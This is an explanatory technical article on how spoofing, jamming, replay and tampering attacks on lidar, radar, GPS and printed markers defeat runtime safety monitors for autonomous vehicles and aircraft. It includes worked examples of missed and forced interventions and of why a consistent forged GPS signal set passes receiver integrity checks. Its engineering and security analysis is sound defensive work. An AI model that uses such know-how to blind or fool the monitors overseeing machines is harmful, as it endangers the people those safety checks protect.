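# Spoofing and jamming of the simple sensors that runtime monitors trust

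## What a runtime monitor does and why it relies on simple sensors

Spoofing and jamming attack a sensor from outside the machine that carries it. Spoofing feeds the sensor a false signal that it processes as genuine, while jamming drowns out the genuine signal so that the sensor yields nothing usable. Air forces have used both against radar since the Second World War, and the spread of satellite navigation has also made them a civilian problem.

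A self-driving car or a delivery robot often runs on neural networks, which learn their behaviour from training data and which nobody can fully verify. Many designers therefore add a runtime monitor, a small, verifiable component that watches the running system and intervenes before it becomes unsafe. Designers can verify the monitor only if they can also verify its sensor processing, so they tend to give it simple signals such as lidar ranges, radar ranges, satellite positions or printed markers. An outsider who can falsify one of those signals can mislead the component that the safety argument depends on.

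### The Simplex design

The standard design for such a monitor is the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha (2008) calls the principle behind it "using simplicity to control complexity" and illustrates it with a sorting example. An engineer has two sorting programs, a slow one that she has proved correct and a fast one too complicated to verify. She runs the fast one, restricts it to rearranging the items, and has a short verified routine check that the output is in order. If the output is out of order or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The combination always sorts correctly, even if the fast program fails.

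A moving machine is harder to monitor, because often nobody can tell whether a given steering command is correct. An engineer can still work out where the command would lead, and Simplex relies on that. In normal operation, an unverified controller, which may be a neural network, drives the machine. A simple, verified fallback controller can bring the machine to safety, for instance by braking to a standstill. The decision module, which is the runtime monitor proper, chooses between the two. Many times a second, it reads the machine's state from the sensors, takes the unverified controller's proposed command, and works out where the machine could be by the next reading. If the fallback controller could still bring the machine to safety from there, the decision module allows the command. Otherwise, the fallback controller takes over. Some designs hand control back as soon as the danger has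 passed, while others wait for a person to acknowledge the event.

Sha's example from practice is the Boeing 777, which has a complex flight controller and a second one based on the control laws of the older 747. The complex controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the second one can handle.

Two related kinds of monitor have been in service for years. Terrain warning systems on airliners compare the aircraft's position (usually from satellite navigation) and altitude with a stored map of the ground ahead. They only warn, and leave the recovery to the crew. Automatic emergency braking in cars uses radar, and in many newer models a camera as well, to measure the distance and closing speed of the vehicle in front. The ground-collision monitor on the F-16 fighter can fly the recovery itself. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues,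 2022) describes a May 2016 incident in which a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The monitor rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The "unverified controller" in this case was the pilot, but the monitor's logic is the same as it would be for an automated controller.

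### Safe, recoverable and trigger sets

The decision module needs a rule for when to switch. Waiting until something has gone wrong is too late. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues point out in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) that even checking whether the next state is safe can be too late, because machines have inertia. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but can no longer stop in time.

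Three sets of states make the rule exact, where a state is a list of the quantities that matter, such as position and speed. The safe set contains every state that breaks no safety rule at the moment. The recoverable set contains every state from which the fallback controller, taking over now, would keep the machine in the safe set for good. The trigger set contains the states in which the monitor stays quiet; when the machine leaves it, the monitor switches to the fallback controller. (Names vary. What Hobbs and colleagues call the "safe set" is the recoverable set here.)

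The trigger set has to lie inside the recoverable set. Otherwise the machine could be in a state where the monitor does nothing and the fallback controller would fail if it took over. The trigger set also has to stop short of the recoverable set's edge, because the machine keeps moving between the monitor's samples. Yang, Islam and colleagues describe a check for this in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*. At each sample, their monitor computes every state the machine could reach under the present command before the next sample. It does nothing only if none of those states is unsafe and every state possible at the next sample is recoverable.

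A short proof by induction shows that the machine never becomes unsafe. The machine starts in a recoverable state. The monitor lets the current controller continue only if its check shows that the state at the next sample will also be recoverable. Otherwise, it switches to the fallback controller, which succeeds because the machine is still in a recoverable state. However, the proof assumes that the sampled state is correct, and Yang and colleagues state that their models assume reliable hardware.

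Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) note in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that overestimating the recoverable set is unsafe, while underestimating it makes the monitor switch too early and lose some of the better controller's performance. Mehmood and colleagues avoid computing the set in advance. Their fallback controller may be unverified, but with each command it must propose a complete plan that ends somewhere permanently safe, such as a standstill. The monitor simulates the plan, accepts it only if it passes, and keeps the last accepted plan in reserve. This removes the need to trust the fallback controller, but the simulation still starts from the measured state.

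### A car at 60 km/h

A braking monitor is a numerical example of the three sets. Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at v = 60 km/h (16.7 m/s), its brakes decelerate it at a = 7 m/s², and they take effect t = 0.5 s after a dangerous reading. The car travels vt, or about 8.3 m, before the brakes take effect, and another v²/2a, or about 19.8 m, before it stops. The monitor must therefore brake when the nearest obstacle is within about 28 m.

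| Set | Condition on the distance d | At 60 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | d > 0 | any distance short of contact |
| Recoverable | d > v²/2a | more than 19.8 m |
| Trigger | d > vt + v²/2a | more than 28.2 m |

The 8.3 m difference between the last two rows is the extra distance needed because of the monitor's half-second delay. The calculation assumes the car does not speed up during the delay; a cautious designer would allow for possible acceleration and brake earlier still. Because the braking term grows with the square of the speed, the same car at 120 km/h needs about 96 m.

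### Why the monitor avoids learned perception

The calculation depends on knowing d. A neural network can estimate d from camera images, and the unverified controller may well use one, but whatever supplies d to the monitor joins the trusted base. *Certified Control*, by Chow, Richmond and colleagues, defines the trusted base as the part of a system on which its critical safety properties depend, so anything outside it can fail without compromising safety. The size of the trusted base matters because verification takes a lot of work. The paper cites seL4, a verified operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines, whose proof ran to about 200,000 lines and took 25 to 30 person-years.

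Chow and colleagues see two obstacles to verifying learned perception. The first is the lack of an exact specification, since engineers use machine learning for perception because nobody can write down which images contain a pedestrian. The second is that the networks are too large and non-linear for automated reasoning tools. The tools have improved since, but Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026). A typical task is to prove that no change below a given size to a particular image alters a classifier's answer. Such a proof covers only small changes to one image, so it does not show that the network will detect every obstacle on a wet night. The missing specification seems the harder problem, because a faster tool does not help if nobody can state what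 it should prove.

In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) reviewed four fatal collisions under automated driving for which investigators had published reports. In all four, the software failed to detect an obstacle or dismissed it: a truck, a crash barrier, a white semi-trailer, and a pedestrian whose classification kept changing. Four cases are few, and Bansal and colleagues note that these failures may not have caused the crashes.

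### What simple sensors offer instead

A monitor that only has to prevent collisions needs much less than a driver does. Bansal and colleagues show that it need not know what an obstacle is, because steering clear of several obstacles requires only the total area that they occupy. According to *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022), it is enough to determine the obstacle's distance within a bounded error and the line on the road that the car must not cross. An engineer can write that down exactly, and a simple sensor can deliver it. A simple sensor is one whose path from raw signal to measurement uses no learned component, so that analysis alone can check it. Four kinds recur in monitors:

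- A lidar sends out laser pulses and times their echoes, which for an object 28 m away take about 190 billionths of a second to return.
- A radar does much the same with radio waves, and also obtains the object's closing speed from the shift in the echo's frequency.
- A satellite positioning receiver compares the arrival times of signals from at least four satellites, whose positions it knows, and solves for its own position and clock error.
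- A fiducial marker is a printed pattern of known size, from whose apparent size and distortion in a camera image ordinary geometry gives the camera's distance and angle.

For lidar, Bansal and colleagues derive a speed limit from the conditions under which an existing algorithm, which groups lidar points by geometry, must detect an obstacle. In their simplified illustration, detection of an obstacle at distance x is certain if its height is at least ax + b, where the constants a and b follow from the lidar's construction. If every obstacle on the road is at least 10 cm tall, the formula gives the distance within which detection is certain, and the car may go only as fast as its brakes can stop it within that distance. For the car at 60 km/h, the distance must be at least 28 m.

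Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built the idea into a small rover with a lidar and a camera. The monitor and the fallback controller use only the lidar. The software discards all points above the rover's height and reduces the rest to three distances, one straight ahead and one at 45 degrees to either side. As these shrink, the monitor caps the speed at 1.5 m/s, then at 1 m/s, and finally stops the rover until a person acknowledges the stop. When the experimenters threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the stop came within the lidar's 100-millisecond cycle. Only the unverified side uses the camera, because lighting and perspective affect images, distances from images are less accurate, and software can interpret lidar data without a learned component.

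Chow and colleagues want a monitor to be verifiable, honest (it intervenes only when necessary) and sound (it prevents collisions across a wide range of ordinary conditions), and they argue that a monitor with its own simple perception cannot be all three. Their example is snow, which reflects lidar pulses. A monitor that brakes for a few close echoes will stop the car on an empty road when it snows, but one that waits for many will miss a motorcycle, which fills only a small part of the view. Software that filtered out the flakes would probably be too complicated to verify.

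Bansal and colleagues avoid the dilemma by guaranteeing detection only under a stated list of constraints. That seems reasonable, though it leaves the car without a proven monitor whenever the constraints fail. Chow and colleagues instead require the complex software to submit signed sensor readings as evidence that its action is safe. Their design also keeps the sensors in the trusted base.

### A guarantee about the measured distance

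The car's monitor compares a measured distance, m, with 28.2 metres because it has no access to the true distance, d. The designer has proved that the car brakes once m falls to 28.2 metres, and that a car that brakes 28.2 metres from an obstacle stops in time. Together, these results guarantee safety only if m matches d.

If the sensor overstates the distance by e metres, the monitor brakes e metres too late, and the car hits the obstacle at a speed of √(2ae). An error of 1 m means an impact at about 13 km/h, and an error of 5 m means one at 30 km/h. If the error is 19.8 m or more, the car hits the obstacle at the full 60 km/h, before its brakes take effect. The monitor's code works correctly in all these cases. A false speed reading has a similar effect. If the sensor reads 50 km/h when the car is doing 60 km/h, the monitor does not brake until the obstacle is about 21 m away.

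Designers can allow for ordinary sensor errors by adding a buffer. If tests show that a sensor is never off by more than 1 m, a trigger distance of 29.2 m restores the guarantee. But an attacker who controls the signal can cause larger errors than the tests found.

A distance reading that is too long produces a missed intervention, in which the monitor does not act although the system is in danger. If an attacker makes the reading too short, the result is a forced intervention, and the car brakes hard on an empty road. A missed intervention leads to a crash only if the unverified controller is also driving towards the obstacle, whereas a forced intervention needs only the false signal. That extra condition protects less when the unverified controller uses the same sensor as the monitor. On the rover, the neural network steers by the same three lidar distances that the monitor checks, so one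 false distance would reach both. Nesti and colleagues simulated a different kind of attack, which doubled the network's output, and the monitor held the speed down.

Forced interventions can also lead operators to switch the monitor off. Hobbs and colleagues report that during the development of the F-16 system, one pilot said a single pull-up with no ground in the way would probably lead pilots to do so.

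## Sensor reliability and signal integrity are different properties

Engineers usually express their trust in a sensor as a failure rate. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the vocabulary of the ISO 26262 safety standard for car electronics, defines the failure rate as the probability density of failure divided by the probability that the part has survived so far. Engineers normally assume a constant rate, λ, so the probability that a working part will still work after t hours, called its reliability, is e^(−λt). A lidar with one failure per million hours has a 99% chance of running for 10,000 hours without failing. Aviation regulators set targets in similar terms. According to the training firm Sofema Aviation (2024), a failure counts as "extremely improbable" if its average probability is at most one in a billion per flight hour, or about one failure in 114,000 years of continuous flying.

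A single measurement has signal integrity if it reflects the physical quantity the designers meant it to represent and no outsider has altered it. A radar that works perfectly measures a false echo as precisely as a real one, so it can be fully reliable while the distance it delivers is wrong. Integrity can fail even when the distance is correct, because an outsider who replaces the genuine signal with a forged copy carrying the same distance controls what the monitor receives next.

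### Why an attacker has no failure rate

A braking monitor needs its lidar most in the rare moments when the neural network is driving towards an obstacle. Suppose that once in a million hours the lidar develops a fault that hides obstacles, and that a self-test finds the fault after an hour. The monitor is then blind for one hour in a million. Suppose also that the network heads for an obstacle once in 10,000 hours. If the two events are independent, they coincide about once in 10 billion hours.

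An attacker can make the lidar's errors coincide with the network's, so the two are no longer independent. Someone who waits at a bend where the network tends to miss the crash barrier can make the lidar report a false distance just when a car heads for the barrier. If the attack works, the chance that the monitor lacks a correct distance when the car needs it rises from one in a million to nearly one at that bend, although the lidar's failure rate has not changed.

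The attacker also chooses the size of the error. ISO's vocabulary gives the example of a system that compares two temperature sensors and switches to a safe state if their readings differ by 5 °C or more. If both sensors fail in a similar way, the difference stays below 5 °C and the system doesn't detect the fault. ISO calls this a common mode failure, and engineers look for shared causes, such as a common power supply, that could produce it by accident. An attacker who controls both signals can produce it deliberately by keeping the two errors equal.

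*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026), a preprint about learned control of mobile phone networks, makes the same distinction for runtime monitors. Earlier work by Kaczmarek treated the monitor as an imperfect detector and used its measured rates of misses and false alarms to derive a limit on the risk over a given period. Al-Eryani argues that no such limit can be derived when an adversary causes the errors, because those errors do not come from a random process with a rate.

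A reliability calculation could include the number of attacks per million kilometres, but that number would reflect the attackers rather than the sensor, and it could change quickly if attack equipment became cheaper or the target more attractive. A good record in past years is therefore much weaker evidence that a sensor will not be attacked than that it will not wear out.

### Where the standards deal with deliberate interference

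The ISO 26262 series covers hazards caused by malfunctions in a car's electronics, and its introduction names two sources of risk: systematic failures, such as design mistakes, and random hardware failures. ISO defines a fault as an abnormal condition that can cause a part to fail. A lidar that correctly times a false pulse has no fault in this sense, so a fault analysis would miss the attack. The 2018 edition added references to cybersecurity but leaves the security work to others. Ward (2019), in *IEC 61508 and cybersecurity*, explains that this edition requires companies to consider communication channels with related disciplines and has an informative annex on where safety and cybersecurity meet.

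ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021) covers deliberate interference with cars. It defines an attack as a set of deliberate actions and expresses risk through the attack's feasibility and impact, with no counterpart to λ. It also requires companies to set up communication channels with related disciplines such as functional safety, for example to discuss security requirements that compete with safety requirements. A third standard, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers sensors and algorithms that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation. It excludes faults covered by ISO 26262, cybersecurity threats, and deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use. So the same false distance seems to fall under a different standard depending on whether a broken part, a shop window or an attacker caused it.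 The car brakes late in all three cases, and the designer of its monitor has to consider them together.

Aviation makes a similar division. Guidance from the European regulator, EASA, in *AMC 20-42 Airworthiness information security risk assessment* (2020) describes a separate assessment that weighs the severity of an attack's effects against the difficulty of carrying it out. Blecken, Hintze and God (2024), in *Enabling Airworthiness Security by a Holistic Security Engineering Process*, date the obligation to consider aircraft cybersecurity in European certification to 2020. EASA accepts the process in RTCA's *Airworthiness Security Process Specification* (2014), also known as DO-326A, which deals with "intentional unauthorized electronic interaction". But RTCA's definition of that term excludes physical attacks and electromagnetic jamming, and the document does not address navigation services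 that national agencies manage, such as GPS. This wording leaves unclear whether a false satellite signal that reaches the aircraft's own receiver counts as such an interaction. Either way, a manufacturer could follow the whole process without examining what happens when somebody jams the receiver.

### Jamming, spoofing, relay attacks and tampering

Jamming blocks a sensor's signal. Satellite positioning is especially vulnerable to it because the signals are very weak when they reach the ground. Spoofing supplies a false signal, such as a fake lidar echo from an object that does not exist.

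In a relay attack, the attacker captures a genuine signal and sends it on later or from elsewhere. Car thieves do this with keyless entry systems by picking up the signal of a key inside the house and passing it on to the car outside. The car unlocks because the key's code is correct, but the code does not show how far away the key is. In tampering, the attacker physically alters, copies or moves an object that the sensor relies on, such as a printed marker.

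Writers on the subject do not always separate the two properties. *SoK* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2022), a review of attacks on robotic vehicles, uses "spoofing" for projected laser light, stickers on road signs, and real objects placed where they will mislead the vehicle's lidar software. It leaves out jamming because jamming blocks data instead of changing it, gives the attacker less control and is usually easy to detect. But jamming can still harm a monitor, because a monitor that loses its only sensor must still do something, and whatever it does may suit the attacker.

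The distinction also determines which defences can work. Verifying a message's sender can expose a forgery, but it does not protect against noise or detect a relayed message, whose content is genuine.

### Missed and forced interventions

The monitor of the car at 60 km/h brakes at a measured distance of 28.2 m, so a missed intervention requires a reading that is too long, and a forced intervention requires one that is too short. The two attacks also differ in how long the false readings must last. Suppose the lidar delivers ten readings a second and the monitor acts on each one. A single reading that is too short is enough to start the brakes. To hide an obstacle until braking can no longer reduce the impact, the attacker must keep the measured distance too long while the car covers the 19.8 m from the trigger distance to the point 8.3 m from the obstacle. That takes about 1.2 seconds, or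 twelve readings in a row. A single correct reading during that time makes the monitor brake, late but early enough to reduce the impact.

A designer could make forced interventions harder to cause by requiring several short readings before the car brakes. But each extra reading takes a tenth of a second, in which the car travels another 1.7 m towards an obstacle that may be real. A larger safety buffer makes missed interventions harder to cause but forced ones easier, because a false object further away is then enough to stop the car.

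Jamming a lidar can produce either result, depending on how the designer chose to handle missing echoes. If the software treats a lack of echoes as a clear road, jamming leads to a missed intervention, and if it treats that lack as a danger, the car brakes.

Xu and colleagues describe how an attacker can make a drone land by shifting its apparent position into a no-fly zone. If an attacker instead shifted the apparent position from inside the zone to outside, a monitor that relies on position would not trigger while the drone flew in the zone.

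A forced intervention can itself be dangerous. Xu and colleagues give the example of a car that brakes hard on a motorway for a nonexistent obstacle and may be hit from behind. The monitor's safety argument depends on a standstill being safe, which is only true if the traffic behind can stop too.

It is less clear how easily an attacker could cause such braking. In *SoK*, a review of 121 papers, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) trace a false lidar object through a car's software and find that the car brakes hard at once only if the object appears very close. Creating objects within 5 m remains difficult against modern lidars and robust detectors. They consider it more feasible to create a false vehicle at medium range that persists over many readings, so that the car's prediction software calculates that a collision is coming. Both attacks work through the ordinary driving software. A simple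 monitor would brake for anything at 25 m without first predicting a collision, so its simplicity may make it easier to attack in this way.

### Three adversaries

Al-Eryani distinguishes three adversaries that discussions of runtime monitors tend to confuse. In the preprint, a learned controller balances load between neighbouring cells of a mobile network, and a monitor switches to a fallback controller before a cell becomes overloaded. The monitor gets some of its measurements from handset reports and others from counters inside the base station.

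The truthful adversary uses its own handsets to create a real condition, which the handsets then report correctly. Every cryptographic check passes because nobody has forged anything. The monitor still contains this adversary because it receives the true state, and the fallback controller takes over once that state leaves the trigger set, while recovery is still possible. For the car, this adversary is somebody who pushes a trolley onto the road. The lidar measures the distance correctly and the car brakes.

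This containment depends on Al-Eryani's assumptions that outside disturbances stay within a known bound and that the fallback controller can act more strongly than the learned one. If the trolley rolls out 10 m in front of the car, the state is immediately outside the recoverable set, and the car hits the trolley at about 57 km/h even though the lidar works perfectly. The truthful adversary can also trigger the fallback controller repeatedly. Al-Eryani writes that an adversary who can reach the edge of the trigger set "owns the switch". The preprint's introduction calls the truthful attack the strongest form because it needs no forgery, but its theorems do not cover this adversary. The attack passes every authentication check, but as long as the model's assumptions hold, it disrupts the operator's service without compromising safety.

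The theorems concern the channel adversary, who can write arbitrary values on up to q measurement channels, where q is the attack budget. A monitor's safety proof assumes that the sampled state is correct, and this adversary can make that assumption false. Suppose the monitor reads only one distance and the attacker sets it to 40 m. The monitor receives the same input whether the obstacle is 40 m or 20 m away, so it must respond the same way, and no improvement to its software can change that. Other, uncorrupted measurements might distinguish the two cases, and Al-Eryani's main theorem gives the condition under which they do.

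The channel adversary can also influence the learned controller, for instance through a poisoned model, and so can both silence the monitor and steer the car towards the obstacle. A roadside attacker usually has less power, because they normally cannot reach the neural network except through a sensor it shares with the monitor, and physics limits the signals they can produce. A guarantee against the channel adversary would therefore also hold against a roadside attacker who corrupts no more than q channels. But if a monitor fails against the channel adversary in theory, there may not yet be a real attacker who could exploit the weakness.

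The infrastructure adversary changes the physical system under control (the plant), its response to commands, or the relation between its state and the measurements. In the mobile network, this would be someone who has taken over a base station. For the car, oil on the road would have a similar effect. If the oil reduces the braking deceleration from 7 to 2 m/s², the car needs about 78 m to stop, but the monitor still brakes 28.2 m from the obstacle, and the car reaches it at about 51 km/h. The distance and speed readings were correct throughout, but the deceleration in the designer's formula was wrong. Al-Eryani's results do not apply to this adversary.

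### Four hard cases

A signal is authentic if it comes unaltered from its proper source, and a measurement is true if it matches the quantity the monitor needs. Four cases show how one can hold without the other, and in all of them the sensor works perfectly.

| Case | Has reliability failed? | Has authenticity failed? | Has truth failed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real obstacle placed on purpose | No | No | No |
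| Mirror in the path of a lidar pulse | No | No, the light is the lidar's own | Yes |
| Genuine marker moved to another wall | No | No, the print is genuine | Yes, for the position on the map |
| Replayed satellite signal | No | Only in its timing and origin | Yes |

The truthful adversary put the obstacle in the road without attacking the sensor. Braking for it is correct, even if it is an empty cardboard box, because the monitor's task is to keep clear of objects without identifying them, and there really is an object at the measured distance.

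A mirror deflects the lidar's pulse toward another object, and the pulse returns by the same path. The lidar calculates the distance from the total travel time and places the object in the direction it fired. If the mirror is 28 m ahead and the pulse travels another 15 m to a wall at the side, the lidar registers an object 43 m ahead. The reading can never be shorter than the distance to the mirror, so a mirror that blocks the car's lane causes missed interventions. This is close to a relay attack because genuine light arrives by a false route, but the mirror contains no electronics. A polished truck can cause the same error without an attacker.

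Moving the marker is a case of tampering. A robot's camera still gives the correct distance and angle to the marker, because that calculation depends only on how the print looks. The error arises when the software looks up the marker's position on a stored map. If somebody has moved the marker 5 m along the wall, the robot's calculated position is 5 m off. If they have moved it to an adjoining wall at a right angle to the first, the calculated heading is also wrong by 90 degrees. The measurement would still be correct for a monitor that only has to keep its distance from the marker.

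A replayed satellite signal is harder to classify because it is only partly inauthentic. An attacker records the signals at one place and plays them back at another. The navigation messages are unaltered, so a digital signature on them remains valid, but the signals arrive late and from the wrong source. Because the recording delays all the signals equally, the receiver treats the delay as an error in its own clock and reports the position of the antenna that made the recording.

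## Satellite positioning: jamming, spoofing and replay

A satellite receiver has to work out the time as well as its position, so it can mistake the delay in a replayed signal for an error in its own clock. Each navigation satellite broadcasts a repeating code, along with the time of sending and the data needed to calculate the satellite's position. The receiver generates the same code and shifts its copy in time until the two line up. The shift gives the travel time, which is multiplied by the speed of light to get the distance to the satellite.

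Light covers about 300 m in a microsecond, so a timing error of 1 microsecond makes a distance 300 m too long or too short. The satellites carry atomic clocks. An ordinary receiver has a cheap quartz clock, which can easily be wrong by much more than a microsecond, but the error is the same for every satellite, so the receiver can treat it as one more unknown. Engineers call the measured distance to satellite number i a pseudorange:

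ρᵢ = |x − sᵢ| + cb

Here x is the receiver's position, sᵢ the satellite's position, b the error of the receiver's clock and c the speed of light. The position has three coordinates and the clock error adds a fourth unknown, so a receiver needs at least four satellites.

If every signal arrives 1 microsecond late, the clock offset b grows by 1 microsecond and the position stays correct. If only one of four signals is late, the receiver cannot attribute the delay to its clock, and its calculated position is typically off by hundreds of metres. An attacker who controls the arrival times of the individual signals therefore controls the calculated position, even if every message is genuine.

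### Weak signals and jamming

The satellites are more than 20,000 km away, and Hunt, in *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*, compares the strength of their signals to a couple of light bulbs. Received power falls with the square of the distance, so the signal from an equally strong transmitter 20 km from the receiver would arrive a million times stronger. The satellite signal is fainter than the receiver's own electronic noise, and the receiver finds it only because it knows the signal's code in advance and can add up many repetitions. A jammer raises the noise until the code no longer stands out.

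Aircraft are particularly exposed to interference. The signals travel in straight lines, so an aircraft at altitude is within sight of more transmitters than a car is, according to the RNT Foundation's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide* (2026). A warning to pilots about a US military test in New Mexico in May 2026 said that GPS might fail within about 440 km at 10,000 feet and within about 680 km at 40,000 feet and above, according to the *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026) from the NTSB, the US accident investigator.

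Jamming is usually easy to notice. *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference Jamming and Spoofing* (2026), by CANSO, an association of air traffic control providers, states that aircraft systems generally detect the effects of jamming and often alert the crew. The main jamming sources it names are military transmitters and "personal privacy devices", small jammers that are illegal in many countries.

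### How a false signal displaces the genuine one

The codes of the civil signals are public because anyone who builds a receiver needs them. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *GPS Interference* notes that the signals are neither authenticated nor encrypted and that most devices accept them without checking. The exception is the European Galileo system, which has recently begun to sign its messages (Strohmeier, Figuet and Monstein, 2025).

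A receiver tracks each satellite by keeping its own copy of the satellite's code aligned with the incoming signal. If a false copy arrives with the same timing and more power, the receiver follows it without detecting a change. If the false copy's timing then shifts, the calculated distance shifts too. A receiver that has lost the genuine signals, for instance through jamming, searches for them again and may lock onto stronger false ones. Spoofing a receiver this way is easier to detect because it leaves a gap in the position data.

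In *On the Requirements for Successful GPS Spoofing Attacks* (2011), Tippenhauer, Pöpper and colleagues examined how closely a false signal must match the genuine one for the takeover to go unnoticed. They also found that an attack from a single antenna has a weakness, because all receivers that pick up the same false signals calculate the same position, wherever they are. Two receivers at opposite ends of a ship would therefore report the same position, although their owner knows they are 60 m apart.

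A team from the University of Texas at Austin under Todd Humphreys demonstrated a takeover at sea in 2013 on a 65-metre yacht in the Mediterranean, with the owner's consent. The team's signal made the yacht appear to drift off its planned line, so the crew steered to correct it. The yacht had actually been on the line, and the correction moved it onto a parallel course hundreds of metres away. The chart on the bridge showed a straight track and no alarm sounded. The crew and the autopilot responded correctly to the false position, as a runtime monitor would.

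Replay doesn't require forging a signal, and it has happened by accident. Aircraft hangars sometimes have a re-radiator, which picks up GPS signals on the roof and retransmits them indoors so that mechanics can test receivers. If the signal leaks out, a receiver outside can calculate the position of the roof antenna instead of its own. Slides by the FAA (2016) list cases in which badly installed or modified re-radiators disrupted aircraft receivers or unintentionally spoofed them, including false ground proximity warnings in Germany in May 2010.

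The US Army appears to prefer that civil aircraft be jammed rather than spoofed. According to the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *NTSB Investigates GPS Jamming in New Mexico Plane Crash* (2026), some tests at the Army's White Sands range in New Mexico involve false GPS signals, and the Army has placed jammers along the edge of the range to drown them out. Nearby aircraft then lose GPS altogether. This is a nuisance, but it is better than a wrong position that looks right, because the crew knows it has no position.

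### The receiver's consistency test

A receiver can usually pick up more than the four satellites it needs, and it can use the extra ones to check the satellites against each other, which is called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). For example, four beacons stand along a straight road at −500 m, 0 m, 1,000 m and 1,500 m. A car is at 400 m, and its clock error makes every measured distance 30 m too long. The only unknowns are the position and the clock error, so one beacon on each side of the car would be enough to find both. The beacon at 0 m gives 430 m and the one at 1,000 m gives 630 m, and only a position of 400 m with a clock error of 30 m fits both measurements.

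The other two beacons are spare, so they can be used to test the readings. The two beacons to the west are 500 m apart, so their readings must differ by 500 m, and the same goes for the two to the east.

| Beacon | Genuine signals, car at 400 m | One faulty beacon | All four forged for 700 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| −500 m | 930 m | 1,030 m | 1,230 m |
| 0 m | 430 m | 430 m | 730 m |
| 1,000 m | 630 m | 630 m | 330 m |
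| 1,500 m | 1,130 m | 1,130 m | 830 m |
| Difference, west | 500 m | 600 m | 500 m |
| Difference, east | 500 m | 500 m | 500 m |

The faulty beacon fails the test, while the forged set passes it, and the receiver reports that the car is at 700 m.

Satellite positioning works the same way in three dimensions. Real pseudoranges contain errors of a few metres, so the receiver finds the position and clock error that best fit all of them. It then adds up the squares of the remaining differences and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold that ordinary errors rarely reach. Five satellites are enough to detect a fault but not to identify the faulty satellite. Whichever one the receiver leaves out, the other four fit perfectly, because four equations with four unknowns normally have an exact solution. With six satellites, the receiver can identify the faulty one, because the remaining five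 agree only when that one is left out.

To make a receiver calculate a false position x′ and clock error b′, an attacker must supply the pseudorange |x′ − sᵢ| + cb′ for every satellite i, where sᵢ is the satellite's position and c is the speed of light. A receiver that was really at x′ with clock error b′ would measure the same pseudoranges, so no test that uses only pseudoranges can distinguish the two cases, however many satellites there are. Adding satellites also does little to hinder the attacker, because one transmitter can forge all their signals.

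The RAIM test can work in the attacker's favour. If a receiver tracks six satellites and five of the signals are forged and agree with each other, the test discards the sixth, the only genuine one, as faulty. RAIM's designers assumed that satellites fail independently and rarely, which is reasonable for broken satellite clocks but not for forged signals.

A forged set of signals can still cause a sudden jump in position or time, which a receiver or an aircraft computer can look for. A slow drift is harder to detect, even for an aircraft that compares the result with its inertial sensors.

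### Terrain warnings

Terrain warning systems are probably the most widely used monitors that depend on satellite positioning. Regulators certify them and require them on airliners. The older part uses a radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground directly below, so it gives little notice of a steep slope ahead. The newer forward-looking part searches a stored map for high ground along the flight path. Slides from a 2024 FAA meeting state that GPS makes this function possible, and that an aircraft may be unable to recognise a false GPS signal or "deselect" it.

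Suppose an aircraft is flying level at 3,000 m above the sea and a false signal places it just short of a 3,500 m mountain. The terrain warning system calculates from its map that the flight path runs into the mountain, and the crew hears "Pull up!" This is a forced intervention. If the aircraft is really approaching the mountain and the false signal places it over the sea, the system gives no warning, which is a missed intervention. The software and the map work correctly in both cases. At a cruising height of 11,000 m, above every mountain on Earth, a false warning also requires a false altitude. The same forged signals can provide one to systems that use satellite altitude.

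When GPS is jammed, the forward-looking function has no position and cannot warn of anything, but the crew will usually know that GPS is lost. The radio altimeter still works because it measures height above the ground directly.

Hunt describes false "pull up" commands on airliners in the Middle East and around the Baltic and Black Seas, where armed forces interfere with GPS mainly to stop drones and missiles. Ron Hay, president of the international pilots' federation IFALPA, told her that fellow pilots regularly encounter these false commands and that they are "becoming normalized". An anonymous airline pilot said that crews sometimes have to silence the alarms with the terrain inhibit switch and disconnect their clocks from GPS.

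The FAA slides give pilots two basic rules, which are to trust their instruments and to follow standard procedures. They also say that nobody can mute or turn down the spoken warnings, and that a pilot must either ignore a warning or carry out the mandatory evasive manoeuvre. These instructions are hard to reconcile, since a pilot who ignores a warning is not trusting the instrument. At cruising height the choice is usually easy, because the pressure altimeter, which does not depend on GPS, shows that the aircraft is far above any mountain. On a night approach into a valley, the crew has much less information for judging whether a warning is false.

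Crews stop listening to terrain warnings when almost all of them are false. Suppose a crew hears a genuine warning once in 100,000 flights, but on a route past a region with spoofing, every twentieth flight brings a false one. On that route, only about one warning in 5,000 is genuine. A pilot who ignored them all would almost always be right, and would be used to ignoring them when a genuine one came. An inhibited system is worse, because it gives no warning at all. In either case, the spoofing has caused a missed intervention, although the people transmitting the signals were not trying to hide a mountain and may not even know the airliner is there.

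The FAA (2024) warns in slides that a higher workload and desensitisation can contribute to an accident or directly cause one. Its GNSS Interference Resource Guide, revised in March 2026, lists mistrust of cockpit systems and delayed or inaccurate responses to alerts among the possible effects on pilots, according to the RNT Foundation, which reprints the guide's opening. Hunt quotes the FAA as saying that once trust in these systems is lost, "it can be difficult to regain."

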